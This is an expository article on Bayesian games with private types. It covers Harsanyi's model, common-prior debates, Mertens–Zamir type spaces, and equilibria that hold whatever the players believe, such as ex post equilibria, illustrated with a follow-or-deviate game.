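# Bayesian Games with Private Types, and Equilibria That Do Not Depend on Beliefs

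## Players, types and beliefs in a Bayesian game

A Bayesian game is a game theory model of people or organisations who must choose without knowing everything that matters about one another. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, such as prices in a market with two sellers, bids in an auction, or offers in a negotiation. In its simplest models, every player knows every other player's payoffs, meaning how much each possible outcome is worth to them. Real bidders, however, seldom know what their rivals would pay, and real firms seldom know their rivals' costs. In a Bayesian game, each player has private characteristics, called the player's type, and holds beliefs about the other players' types in the form of probabilities.

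John Harsanyi introduced the model in three papers in 1967 and 1968, part of the work for which he shared the 1994 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences. Economists now use the model to study auctions, contracts, signalling and the financing of public goods. A player's best choice in such a game usually depends on the player's beliefs, which nobody can observe directly. Many theorists have therefore looked for games in which a player's best choice stays the same whatever anyone believes about anyone's type.

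### The infinite regress

*Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) starts from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's distinction between games with complete and incomplete information. In a game with complete information, all players know the rules, including everyone's payoffs and available strategies, while in a game with incomplete information some players do not. Poker has complete but imperfect information, because players know the rules and the make-up of the deck but cannot see each other's hands. By the 1960s theorists had written a great deal about imperfect information but very little about incomplete information, although it arises in many economic, political and military situations.

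A regress of expectations held them back. Take two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it expects the second firm's costs to be, since those costs affect the second firm's price. But the second firm's price also depends on what it expects the first firm's costs to be, so the first firm needs an expectation about that expectation. The second firm is in the same position, which calls for a third layer, and so on without end. Each layer is a probability distribution over the distributions one layer down. With *n* players, each must form *n* − 1 expectations of the first order and (*n* − 1)² of the second. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that are best responses to one another. Until someone could write down the players' beliefs compactly, there was no definite game in which to look for one.

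Harsanyi avoided the regress by replacing the original game with a new one. He first treated players' uncertainty about the physical results of actions, one another's tastes and one another's available strategies as uncertainty about payoffs. (An unavailable strategy is equivalent to an available one that always gives the player a disastrous payoff.) He then combined each player's private information, meaning the unknown parameters of that player's payoffs and beliefs, into a single list. Each possible value of the list is a type. In the new game, a lottery first draws a type for every player from a probability distribution that all of them know. Each player learns only its own type and then acts.

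This second game has complete information because every player knows its rules, including the odds of the lottery. As in poker, the players cannot see some of the chance moves, and game theory already had tools for such games. Four chance moves are enough for the two firms. Two determine each firm's costs and finances, and two determine how much each firm learns about the other.

Replacing the original game with the lottery game relies on what Harsanyi called the Bayesian hypothesis, that a player who faces unknown quantities assigns probabilities to them and maximises expected payoff. Such a player treats a personal probability of 0.3 exactly like an objective chance of 0.3. So if the lottery's probabilities, given a player's type, equal that type's beliefs in the original game, the player faces the same decision in both games.

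The lottery need not be a real event. *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium* (Battigalli, 2023) distinguishes "genuine" incomplete information from asymmetric information about a real first move of chance, and notes that the same mathematics can represent either. Harsanyi preferred to picture the players as drawn from populations of possible players. He also reported an alternative by the economist Reinhard Selten, in which every possible type is a separate player who picks a strategy in advance, and a lottery then selects one type for each role to actually play. If the first role has three possible types and the second has two, Selten's game has five players.

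### The parts of the model

In the usual notation, a Bayesian game has a set of players and, for each player $i$, a set of actions and a set of types $T_i$, called the type space. A payoff function $u_i(a,t)$ gives player $i$'s payoff when the players take the actions $a$ and have the types $t$. Each type $t_i$ also has a belief $p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)$, a probability distribution over the other players' types. In robust mechanism design, which deals with cases where beliefs are in doubt, "type space" covers these beliefs as well. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 13*, point out that the private information in a type need not concern payoffs, since players may differ only in what they know.

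A prior is the distribution from which the lottery draws the types. If all players share one prior $\pi$, it is a common prior, and each type's belief follows from it by conditioning:

$$p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)=\frac{\pi(t_i,t_{-i})}{\sum_{t'_{-i}}\pi(t_i,t'_{-i})}.$$

A strategy $s_i$ is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to each of player $i$'s possible types. Player $i$ knows its own type, but its strategy covers every possible type because the other players cannot tell which type they face and have to consider what each one would do.

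The model has three stages. Ex ante, before the lottery, nobody knows any type. At the interim stage each player knows its own type and has beliefs about the rest, and this is when players choose. Ex post, all the types are in the open. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that every type of every player maximises its expected payoff at the interim stage, given its beliefs and the others' strategies. For every player $i$, every type $t_i$ and every alternative action $a_i$,

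$$\sum_{t_{-i}}p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,u_i\big(s_i(t_i),s_{-i}(t_{-i}),t\big)\;\ge\;\sum_{t_{-i}}p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,u_i\big(a_i,s_{-i}(t_{-i}),t\big).$$

One could instead ask each player to choose the best complete plan ex ante. Manea shows in *Bayesian Games* that the two conditions select the same strategies if a common prior gives every type a positive probability. They differ when types lie on a continuum, because each type has probability zero and could choose a suboptimal action without lowering the player's ex ante expected payoff. This is the reason to prefer the interim condition. If there are finitely many players, actions and types, at least one equilibrium exists. The proof treats each type as a separate player, as Selten did, and applies John Nash's existence theorem for ordinary games.

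### The follow-or-deviate game

Two parties choose at the same time whether to follow a protocol, meaning an agreed procedure, or deviate from it. If both follow, each gets 4; if both deviate, each gets 1. A party that follows alone gets 0, and a party that deviates alone gets *T*, its private type.

| Payoff to a party | The other follows | The other deviates |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 4 | 0 |
| Deviate | *T* | 1 |

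Let *T* be either 2 or 6. The lottery draws the two types independently, each party has type 6 with probability *p*, and both parties know *p*.

A party of type 6 always deviates. It gets 6 by deviating and 4 by following against a follower, and 1 rather than 0 against a deviator. Deviating is best whatever the other party does, so it is a dominant strategy for this type and the choice does not depend on the party's beliefs.

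Type 2 wants to match the other party. Against a follower it prefers following (4 to 2), and against a deviator it prefers deviating (1 to 0). Suppose that the other party follows if its type is 2. It then follows with probability 1 − *p*, and a party of type 2 compares two expected payoffs:

- following pays 4(1 − *p*) + 0 · *p* = 4 − 4*p*;
- deviating pays 2(1 − *p*) + 1 · *p* = 2 − *p*.

Following is at least as good as deviating when 4 − 4*p* ≥ 2 − *p*, which means *p* ≤ 2/3. At *p* = 1/2, following gives a payoff of 2 and deviating gives 1.5. At *p* = 0.8, following gives 0.8 and deviating gives 1.2, so type-2 parties don't cooperate with each other, although each would follow if it knew the other was type 2.

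Below the threshold there is a second equilibrium, in which everyone deviates. If the other party is sure to deviate, following brings 0 instead of 1, so neither type wants to follow alone. This holds at every value of *p*, even at *p* = 0, when both parties know for certain that neither is of type 6. Beliefs about types therefore do not settle what type 2 does. It also matters what each party expects the other to do with its type, and type 2 needs a probability of at least 1/3 that the other will follow. (When *p* is below 2/3 there is also a third equilibrium, in which type 2 follows with probability 1/(3(1 − *p*)) and is exactly indifferent.)

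When *p* = 1/2 and type 2 follows, a party expects 2.75 ex ante. At the interim stage, a party of type 2 expects 2 and a party of type 6 expects 3.5. Ex post, a type-2 party that has met a type-6 party gets 0 and would have done better by deviating. The strategies are therefore not an ex post equilibrium, which would remain an equilibrium if all types were disclosed.

When types are correlated, the relevant belief is the probability a party assigns to the other's type given its own. Suppose that both parties are of type 2 with probability 0.1, both are of type 6 with probability 0.7, and each of the two mixed combinations has probability 0.1. Each party is then of type 6 with probability 0.8, well above the threshold. But a party of type 2 assigns a probability of only 0.1/0.2 = 1/2 to facing type 6, so following remains an equilibrium for it.

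### Play over time, and rules by design

When players move in turn or play more than once, they can learn about each other's types from earlier moves. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium covers such games by specifying both strategies and beliefs at every point of the game. Each player's strategy must be best from every point onward, given the beliefs there. Beliefs must follow from the strategies and the observed moves by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence, whenever the strategies make those moves possible. Otherwise, the basic definition leaves beliefs open. Suppose two parties play the follow-or-deviate game twice, with *p* = 1/2, and that in the first round type 2 follows and type 6 deviates. A party that sees the other follow is then certain that it faces type 2, and follows again if it is type 2 itself. A party that sees the other deviate will deviate in the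 second round. Under these strategies, a type-6 party expects 4.5 over the two rounds if it deviates in the first. It expects 5.5 if it follows in the first round, so that the other believes it is type 2, and deviates in the second. The first-round pattern is therefore an equilibrium when the game is played once but not when it is played twice.

A mechanism is a game whose rules a designer chooses, such as an auction or a voting procedure. The designer does not know the players' types and picks the available actions and their consequences so that play leads to a result the designer wants. In many mechanisms the players report their types, and such a mechanism is truthful if reporting one's real type is a best choice. Truthfulness is strong if honesty is best whatever the others do, and weak if it is best only on average. In the follow-or-deviate game, suppose a designer could fine every deviator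 3. A type-6 party would then get 3 from deviating alone, less than the 4 it gets by following, and following would be best for both types whatever the other party did.

Each party's payoff in that game depends on its own type and both parties' actions, but not on the other party's type. This is called the case of private values. With interdependent values, a player's payoff also depends on the types of others. For example, if deviating meant selling the other party's secret, and only that party knew what the secret was worth, the gain from deviating would depend on the other party's type. A player with interdependent values therefore has to consider what others know as well as what they will do.

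### Do the players share a prior?

Both parties in the example know *p*, and most applied work likewise assumes a common prior. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, treated this as an assumption that could fail. He called a game consistent if one basic distribution generates every player's beliefs, and proved that this distribution is then essentially unique. He recommended consistent models unless there were special reasons to depart from them. Selten's version, which has a separate player for each type, works without consistency because it needs only each type's beliefs and no shared lottery.

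Consistency is a demanding condition all the same. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, take two players with two types each. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the probabilities that the first player's two types put on the second player being of its first type, and let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the corresponding probabilities for the second player's types. When none of these numbers is 0 or 1, a common prior exists only if

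$$\frac{1-a_1}{a_1}\cdot\frac{b_1}{1-b_1}=\frac{1-a_2}{a_2}\cdot\frac{b_2}{1-b_2},$$

and four numbers chosen freely will generally violate it. Suppose in the follow-or-deviate game that the first party always gives the other an even chance of being type 2, whereas the second party thinks, whatever its own type, that the two types match with probability 3/4. The left side is then 3 and the right side 1/3. The first party regards the types as independent, the second regards them as correlated, and no single prior can make both right. Yet the follow equilibrium is still there. A type-2 party in the first role puts 1/2 on meeting type 6, one in the second role puts 1/4, and both figures are below 2/3.

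The same two parties could make a bet that both expect to gain from. If the first pays the second 3 when their types match, and the second pays the first 5 when they do not, each expects to gain 1, whatever its type. Hellman and Levy recount in *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States* that, in finite models, players will agree on bets or trades of this kind if and only if they share no common prior. The result builds on a theorem by Robert Aumann, which implies that people with a common prior cannot openly agree to disagree. Critics argue that the common-prior assumption must therefore be wrong, since people openly disagree and bet all the time. A supporter can reply that much betting has other motives, such as amusement or insurance, though that hardly explains every public disagreement between experts.

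Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists readily accept that each person has their own utility function but have been so reluctant to accept truly personal probabilities. One reason is that a common prior makes models easier to solve. Another is the fear that without it a theorist could explain any behaviour by inventing suitable beliefs. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* rejects the claim that "anything can happen" in models without a common prior.

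Lipman (1995) shows in *Approximately Common Priors* that if the players' priors differ but have the same support, so that they agree on which states are possible, then for any finite number of layers of belief about belief, some model with a common prior matches the original on all those layers. The common prior assumption is therefore essentially irrelevant to any conclusion about a given state that depends only on finitely many layers. It matters when a conclusion depends on the whole infinite sequence, as in Aumann's theorem.

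### Beliefs about beliefs

The layers of belief matter even in a game as small as follow-or-deviate. Suppose a party of type 2 is 90 per cent sure that the other party is also of type 2, but thinks the other puts 90 per cent probability on facing type 6. The first party must then conclude that the other will deviate even if it is of type 2, because the other sees at most a 10 per cent chance of meeting a follower and needs a chance of at least a third to follow. So the first party deviates too, although it is nearly sure that the other is of its own type.

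Harsanyi intended his list of private characteristics to contain all such layers, but he did not prove that it could. Mertens and Zamir proved it. They begin with the set of possible payoff parameters. The first layer of beliefs consists of probability distributions over that set, the second of distributions over the parameters and everyone's first-layer beliefs, and so on. They require coherence, which means that a player's higher layers agree with the lower ones and that players are certain of their own beliefs. In the limit, a type is equivalent to a single probability distribution over the payoff parameters and the other players' types. The resulting universal type space contains every non-redundant model of the situation, meaning every model in which distinct states differ in parameters or beliefs.

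This space is enormous even when the parameters have only two possible values. Mertens and Zamir also proved that a model with finitely many states can approximate any model in the space, which gives some support to the finite models that most people use. But the approximation concerns beliefs, and similar beliefs do not guarantee similar behaviour, as Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game later showed.

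Games with identical layers of belief can also have different equilibria. An example in Manea's lecture notes has two equally likely states. Player 1 can take a safe 0.6, or gamble and win 1 if player 2's action matches the state. Player 2 is indifferent between its actions. If each player has only one type, player 2's action cannot depend on the state, so the gamble has an expected payoff of 0.5 and player 1 plays safe. In a second version, each player has two types, but every type still thinks the states equally likely and knows that the other player does too, so all the layers of belief are the same as before. The two players' types are jointly correlated with the state, though neither type alone is. If player 2 acts on its type, one type of player 1 wins the gamble with probability 2/3 and therefore takes it.

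The choice of type space can also change predictions when an analyst's model includes types that the players themselves have ruled out. *The Context of the Game* (Friedenberg and Meier, 2008) shows that every equilibrium of this larger model remains an equilibrium after removing the extra types. However, some equilibria of the players' own game do not extend to the larger model, even though the players give the extra types probability zero. One cause is that the extra types may have no equilibrium among themselves, in which case the larger model has none.

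A Bayesian game with infinitely many types may have no equilibrium in measurable strategies, the kind for which expected payoffs are well defined. Hellman and Levy describe a three-player example by Robert Simon with a continuum of states, and a two-player example by Hellman that lacks even an approximate equilibrium of this kind. Most existence theorems for infinite type spaces assume a common prior and add conditions on it.

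Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, replace the common prior with a weaker condition called absolute continuity of beliefs. It requires a reference distribution, under which the types and the unknown state are independent, such that no type of any player gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under the reference distribution. They prove that an equilibrium exists under this condition if payoffs are bounded and continuous in actions and the action sets are compact, as finite sets always are. Games with finitely many types meet the condition automatically, but existence without a common prior was already a textbook result for them, so the contribution is to games with infinitely many types. For example, two players who each believe the other's type is normally distributed around their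 own, but who disagree about the variance, have no common prior and still satisfy the condition.

The proof converts differences in belief into differences in payoff. It treats the reference distribution as a common prior, multiplies each payoff by the ratio of the player's actual belief to the reference probability, and applies the older theorems to the altered game. For the two parties who disagreed about whether their types match, the reference can be even odds. A type-2 party in the second role believes it will meet its own type with probability 3/4, so its payoffs from such meetings are multiplied by 1.5 and its payoffs from meeting type 6 are halved. At even odds, following is now worth 0.5 · 1.5 · 4 = 3 and deviating is worth 0.5 · 1.5 · 2 + 0.5 · 0.5 · 1 = 1.75, the same values this party expected under its own beliefs. The method fails if all players observe the same signal from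 a continuum, such as a price that can take any value, because each type is then certain of one exact value and no reference distribution can give positive probability to every value.

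## When an equilibrium holds whatever the players believe

In the follow-or-deviate game, type 2's best choice depends on its beliefs, but type 6 can ignore its beliefs because it has a dominant strategy. Ex post equilibria and type-independent best responses also do not depend on beliefs about types, even in games where no player has a dominant strategy. These two conditions and dominance are easy to confuse because all three often hold together in simple games.

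### Dominance, ex post equilibrium and type-independent best responses

A strategy $s_i$ is dominant if it is best for player $i$ whatever the others do. For every combination of types $t$, every combination $a_{-i}$ of the others' actions and every alternative action $a_i$,

$$u_i\big(s_i(t_i),a_{-i},t\big)\;\ge\;u_i\big(a_i,a_{-i},t\big).$$

The others may act foolishly or at random, and the player still has no reason to change.

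In an ex post equilibrium, each player's action only has to be best against the actions that the others' strategies prescribe. But it has to be best at every type profile, meaning every combination of one type per player. For every $t$, every player $i$ and every $a_i$,

$$u_i\big(s_i(t_i),s_{-i}(t_{-i}),t\big)\;\ge\;u_i\big(a_i,s_{-i}(t_{-i}),t\big).$$

If the players learned all the types afterwards, none would regret their choice. But each player still relies on the others to play their equilibrium strategies.

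A type-independent best response is one action $a_i^*$ that is best for every type of player $i$, given the others' equilibrium actions. If every player has one, then for every $t$, $i$ and $a_i$,

$$u_i\big(a_i^*,a_{-i}^*,t\big)\;\ge\;u_i\big(a_i,a_{-i}^*,t\big).$$

Dominant strategies always form an ex post equilibrium, because an action that is best against anything the others could do is also best against what they actually do. Type-independent best responses form one as well. If each player's strategy is $s_i(t_i)=a_i^*$ for all its types, the last inequality becomes the ex post condition. The action $a_i^*$ need not be dominant, since it may be a poor reply to actions other than $a_{-i}^*$.

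| | Best against | Relies on the others' play? | Can the action vary with the type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant strategy | every action of the others | no | yes |
| Ex post equilibrium | the others' equilibrium actions, at every type profile | yes | yes |
| Type-independent best responses | the others' equilibrium actions, which never vary | yes | no |

The last column matters for privacy. If every type takes the action $a_i^*$, an observer who sees it learns nothing about the type. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a type given the action is its prior probability times $P(a_i^*\mid t_i)/P(a_i^*)$, where the numerator and denominator are both 1. Dominant strategies can instead reveal the types completely, as in an example from *A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011) with two players, two types each and the actions F and B. One type of each player does best with F and the other with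 B, whatever the opponent does, so anyone who sees the actions can infer the types.

Under private values, ex post equilibrium and dominance coincide if every combination of the others' actions is chosen by some combination of their types. For any actions $a_{-i}$, there are then types of the others that choose them. The ex post condition at those types makes $s_i(t_i)$ a best reply to $a_{-i}$, and since the others' types don't affect player $i$'s payoff, it is a best reply to $a_{-i}$ whatever their types are. This is why truthful reporting that is best ex post is also dominant in a private-values mechanism where any report could be the player's true type. If the others' actions don't depend on their types, they use only one combination, so the ex post condition requires a best reply only to that combination, and the two conditions differ the most.

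### The every-prior theorem

According to *Prior Independent Equilibria and Linear Multi-dimensional Bayesian Games* (Edalat and Hossein Ghorban, 2018), a strategy profile is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium for every prior if and only if, at every type profile, the actions it prescribes are a Nash equilibrium of the game with those types known. A strategy profile that meets this condition is called an ex post equilibrium.

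The proof has two directions. Suppose that $s$ is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium for every prior. Pick any type profile $t$ and choose the prior that gives it probability 1. Type $t_i$ is then certain that the others have types $t_{-i}$, so all terms but one in its expected payoff have weight zero. What is left is

$$u_i\big(s_i(t_i),s_{-i}(t_{-i}),t\big)\ge u_i\big(a_i,s_{-i}(t_{-i}),t\big),$$

which is the condition for a Nash equilibrium at $t$.

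Now suppose that this inequality holds at every type profile. Fix a player, one of its types $t_i$ and an alternative action $a_i$. There is one inequality for each combination $t_{-i}$ of the others' types. Multiply each by the probability $p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)$, which cannot be negative, and add them up:

$$\sum_{t_{-i}}p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,u_i\big(s_i(t_i),s_{-i}(t_{-i}),t\big)\ge\sum_{t_{-i}}p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,u_i\big(a_i,s_{-i}(t_{-i}),t\big).$$

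This is the definition of a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. With infinitely many types, integrals replace the sums.

The second direction does not use a common prior. Each type can have its own beliefs, and these can contradict everyone else's, since the weights only have to be non-negative. The first direction also works with priors that are nearly concentrated on a single type profile, which matters because a fully concentrated prior may seem artificial. If a player could gain by deviating at some profile, it could also gain in expectation under any prior that makes the profile likely enough. In the follow-or-deviate game, for example, type 2 stops following once the probability of type 6 passes 2/3.

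The ideas behind the theorem are older than 2018. Bengt Holmström and Roger Myerson had separated the ex ante, interim and ex post stages, and Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris had defended ex post equilibrium in mechanism design because players who learned one another's types would have no reason to change their actions. Edalat, Hossein Ghorban and Ghoroghi acknowledge both contributions in *Ex Post Nash Equilibrium in Linear Bayesian Games for Decision Making* (2018), the journal version of the work. Apt had already described an ex post equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium at every type profile.

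Apt worked with pre-Bayesian games, which have players, actions, types and payoffs but no probabilities. He credits the idea to papers by Nathanaël Hyafil and Craig Boutilier (2004), Itai Ashlagi and colleagues (2006), and Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas (2006). Nobody can compute an expected payoff in such a game, so Bayesian Nash equilibrium is undefined, but dominance and ex post equilibrium need no probabilities. The theorem is that the ex post equilibria of a pre-Bayesian game are exactly the strategies that remain in equilibrium whichever prior one adds.

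### Following when no type gains too much

Suppose that in the follow-or-deviate game no player's private payoff *T* from deviating alone can exceed 4, the payoff from following together. If the other player follows, following yields 4 and deviating yields *T*, so following is a best response for every type. "Both follow" is therefore a pair of type-independent best responses, and by the theorem it is an equilibrium under every prior. The probabilities of the types don't matter because the other player follows whatever its type. Following is not dominant, however, because against a deviator it yields 0 and deviating yields 1.

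They drop out only for types. A party still has to expect the other to follow. If it thinks this has probability *q*, following pays 4*q* and deviating pays *Tq* + 1 − *q*, so it should follow when

$$q\;\ge\;\frac{1}{5-T}.$$

The required confidence is 1/3 for a party with *T* = 2, 2/3 for one with *T* = 3.5, and 1 for one with *T* = 4. A dominant strategy would be optimal at any level of confidence.

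The equilibrium is not unique, because "both deviate" is also type-independent and holds for any *T*. If each party may have *T* = 2 or *T* = 3, these two equilibria are the only ones that hold under every prior. The other party would have to follow with probability 1/3 to keep type 2 indifferent and with probability 1/2 to keep type 3 indifferent. No single mixture can do both, so the mixed equilibrium that exists when *T* is known disappears.

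The bound on *T* is necessary. A type with *T* = 6 would gain by deviating against a follower, so "both follow" would not be an equilibrium at any type profile that includes it. "Whatever the players believe" refers only to beliefs about the types in the model, and the theorem does not cover types that the model leaves out.

### Payoffs that are linear in a player's own type

With a continuum of types, nobody can check the type profiles one by one. Edalat and Hossein Ghorban look for a shortcut when each player's payoff depends on its own type only, and does so linearly. A type is then a list of *m* non-negative weights that add up to 1, and the payoff is a weighted sum of the payoffs from *m* "basic games" in which the player has to take the same action:

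$$u_i(a,t_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}t_{ij}\,g_{ij}(a).$$

For example, a phone maker might sell one model in the United States, the European Union and China, and keep secret how it divides its investment among them. An extreme type puts all its weight on one basic game.

To show that an equilibrium is type-independent, it is enough to check the extreme types. If the actions $a^*$ are a Nash equilibrium of every basic game, no player gains by switching alone in any of them. For a type in between, the change in payoff from switching is a weighted sum of the changes in the basic games, so it cannot be a gain either, and $a^*$ is still an equilibrium. Edalat and Hossein Ghorban illustrate this with two coordination games in which a safe action always pays the same and a bolder one pays only if both players take it. Both playing safe is an equilibrium of each game and therefore of any mixture of the two.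 The same reasoning applies to the follow-or-deviate game. Any *T* between 0 and 4 is a weighted average of 0 and 4, so it is enough to check that following is a best response to following at those two values.

Matters are harder when different extreme types take different actions. Edalat and Hossein Ghorban concluded that the extreme types still suffice if in-between types mix the extreme types' actions in proportion to their weights. Their own example, a prisoner's dilemma with a social side, refutes this. Each party plays a prisoner's dilemma and at the same time a social game that rewards cooperation for its own sake, and its type θ is the weight it puts on the social game. Let mutual cooperation in the dilemma pay 4, mutual defection 1, lone defection 6 and lone cooperation 0, and let the social game pay 3 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. A party with θ = 0 always defects and one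 with θ = 1 always cooperates. Now take θ = 0.3:

- against a defector, cooperating pays 0.9 and defecting pays 0.7;
- against a cooperator, cooperating pays 3.7 and defecting pays 4.2.

This party does best by doing the opposite of what the other party does. Under the proposed mixture, it cooperates with probability 0.3 and earns 0.76 against a defector, but it would earn 0.9 by always cooperating. No other mixture is a best response to both a defector and a cooperator, and a party that doesn't know the other's type may be facing either.

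Edalat and colleagues give an exact condition in the journal version, for pure strategies only. They assume that each player's available actions consist of one equilibrium action for each basic game, and they look for equilibria in which the extreme type for a game takes that game's action. Such an ex post equilibrium exists if and only if one exists on the "boundary", the set of type profiles in which all players but at most one have extreme types. This means every type of every player must have a single action that is best against every combination of the other players' extreme types. With finitely many types, checking this takes $n\,m^{n-1}$ passes through a player's types, or six for two phone makers in three markets.

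Checking the boundary is enough because an opponent with an intermediate type chooses an action that one of its extreme types also chooses, and the opponent's type affects the player only through that action. Together, the extreme types use every action, so an equilibrium that passes the test is in dominant strategies, which is stronger than the theorem states. The condition is therefore demanding, and a game can have a type-independent equilibrium without satisfying it.

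With the payoffs above, every player with θ up to 1/4 defects whatever the other does, and every player with θ of at least 2/5 cooperates whatever the other does. There is exactly one ex post equilibrium if the type space contains nothing strictly between these thresholds, and none otherwise. In one of Edalat and colleagues' numerical examples, the thresholds are 1/5 and 1/4 and the types are multiples of 1/10, so no type falls between them and the equilibrium exists. When the two thresholds coincide, a player whose type is on the threshold is indifferent, so each of the two players can choose either action at that type, which gives four equilibria.

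All of this trouble arises because a player must take the same action in every basic game. If the phone makers could sell a different model in each market, each could play its equilibrium action in each one, and this would be a best response whatever weights anyone attached to the markets.

### When there is no such equilibrium

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies, for every finite game with known payoffs. There is no such guarantee for ex post equilibria. Apt's lecture chapter *Pre-Bayesian Games* gives a counterexample, with payoffs, in which two players each choose C or D. Player 1 is either type U, for which D is always better, or type B, for which C is always better. Player 2 wants to match player 1's action, and its own type determines only how much it values matching on C and matching on D.

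| Player 2's payoff | Both choose C | Both choose D | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type L | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Type R | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Each type profile has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose D if player 1 is of type U and C if player 1 is of type B. Player 2 can't choose the equilibrium action in both cases, because it doesn't know player 1's type. Mixing doesn't help, because player 2's best reply is strict in each case.

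Given a prior, player 2's problem has a solution, but the solution depends on the prior. If player 1 is of type B with probability *q*, type L should choose C when *q* is at least 1/3, and type R when *q* is at least 2/3. Kojevnikov and Song's existence theorem does not require a common prior, but it also provides an equilibrium for given beliefs, and other beliefs may require a different one.

Edalat and colleagues' version of the trust game also depends on beliefs. A sender can pass money to a receiver, an experimenter triples it, and the receiver may return some. Each player's type sets how much weight they give to money and to conscience. With the types Edalat and colleagues choose, a selfish receiver returns nothing and a prosocial one returns everything. The sender gains 7/4 for each unit sent to a prosocial receiver and loses 1/2 for each unit sent to a selfish one. The sender should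 therefore send everything if they believe the chance of a selfish receiver is below 7/9, and nothing if they believe it is above 7/9.

### Learning the distribution of types

Players whose best choices depend on the prior can try to learn it. A firm that runs an auction in a large market can commission a survey, but Edalat and Hossein Ghorban point out that a market with only a few firms hardly offers a large enough sample. Tao and Xu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, study players who learn by repetition. In every round, new types come from the same unknown distribution. The players know the distribution's family but not its parameter, and they may start with different beliefs about it. After each round all the types become public, and the players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They care only about the current round.

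Tao and Xu prove that play converges to the equilibrium under the true distribution, and they bound how far off it can be after a given number of rounds. Their conditions rule out a game like follow-or-deviate, where learning *p* would still leave open which equilibrium to play. Actions must lie on a continuum, and each player's loss must curve so strongly in its own action that the player always has a single best reply. For the equilibrium to be unique, a player's own action must also affect its marginal loss more than all its rivals' actions together do.

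They compare two ways of handling ignorance about the distribution. In one, players assess the risk from their rivals' types separately from the risk of having the wrong distribution. In the other, they merge both into a single forecast. The two approaches can give different results even for players who maximise expected payoff, because in the merged forecast a player's own type counts as evidence about the distribution. Suppose that each party in the follow-or-deviate game thinks *p*, the probability of type 6, is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The plain average is 0.7, which is above 2/3, so a type-2 party would deviate. But a party is five times as likely to be of type 2 if *p* is 0.5 than if it is 0.9. A type-2 party that takes this into account lowers its estimate to about 0.57, and following becomes an equilibrium choice.

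The difference shrinks with more data, as Tao and Xu prove for their own class of games. If five rounds reveal ten types and five of them are type 6, the odds in favour of *p* = 0.5 are already about 165 to 1, and both calculations give roughly one half.

The strongest assumption here is that types become public after every round. Firms rarely publish their costs, or voters their preferences. If types stay private, players have to learn about them from actions. In an equilibrium where actions don't depend on types, players can therefore never learn the distribution of types from one another's play, though they don't need to know it as long as they stay in that equilibrium.

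### Planning for the worst case

A player can also do without probabilities by planning for the worst case. In a safety-level equilibrium, each type of each player maximises the lowest payoff it could get across the others' possible types, given their strategies. *Pre-Bayesian Games* reports a theorem by Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz that every finite pre-Bayesian game has such an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

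In Apt's counterexample, type L of player 2 would choose C with probability 1/3 and type R with probability 2/3. Each type then expects a payoff of 2/3 whether player 1 is of type U or B. However, a player who does this ignores even very good information. At *q* = 1/2, type L could expect a payoff of 1 by choosing C with certainty.

In the follow-or-deviate game with types 2 and 6, worst-case reasoning prevents cooperation. A type-2 party that follows might meet type 6 and get 0, while deviating guarantees at least 1, so it deviates even if only one party in a thousand is of type 6. Worst-case reasoning suits a player who does not know the odds or must avoid the worst outcome, but it is a poor guide for a player who knows that the worst case is very rare.

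### Belief-free rationalizability

The last approach identifies all the actions that some beliefs could justify, rather than a single prediction. Bergemann and Morris (2017), in *Belief-free rationalizability and informational robustness*, define these actions by repeated deletion. The procedure starts with all actions for all types. In each round, an action is deleted for a type if it is not a best response to any conjecture about the others' types and actions. A conjecture may give weight only to types that the player considers possible and to actions that those types still have. The actions that survive every round are belief-free rationalizable. The procedure depends on which types a player considers possible, but not on how probable the player thinks they are.

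In Apt's counterexample, the first round deletes C for type U and D for type B. Player 2 keeps both actions because it can conjecture either type. In the follow-or-deviate game with types 2 and 6, only deviating survives for type 6, while type 2 keeps both actions as long as it thinks the other party might be type 2. Even if no *T* exceeds 4, both actions survive, since a party may always conjecture that the other will deviate. An ex post equilibrium therefore does not guarantee that players will reach it.

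Bergemann and Morris also show that the surviving set contains all the behaviour that equilibrium could produce if the players could have different priors and extra information, including information about payoffs, that the analyst does not know. Stronger assumptions can narrow the set. Requiring a common prior gives what Bergemann and Morris call Bayes correlated equilibrium. Allowing only extra signals that are irrelevant to payoffs, still without requiring a common prior, gives interim correlated rationalizability.

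The set can also shrink to a single action. Bergemann and Morris prove that this happens when payoffs are insensitive enough to the others' types, and they find the exact limit for games in which best responses are linear. As a simple case, let two players have types and actions between 0 and 1, and suppose that each wants its action to be as close as possible to

$$t_i+b\,(t_j-a_j),$$

its own type plus *b* times the gap between the other's type and the other's action. If the other player matches its action to its type, the gap is zero, and the best reply is $a_i=t_i$. Matching is therefore an ex post equilibrium for any *b*.

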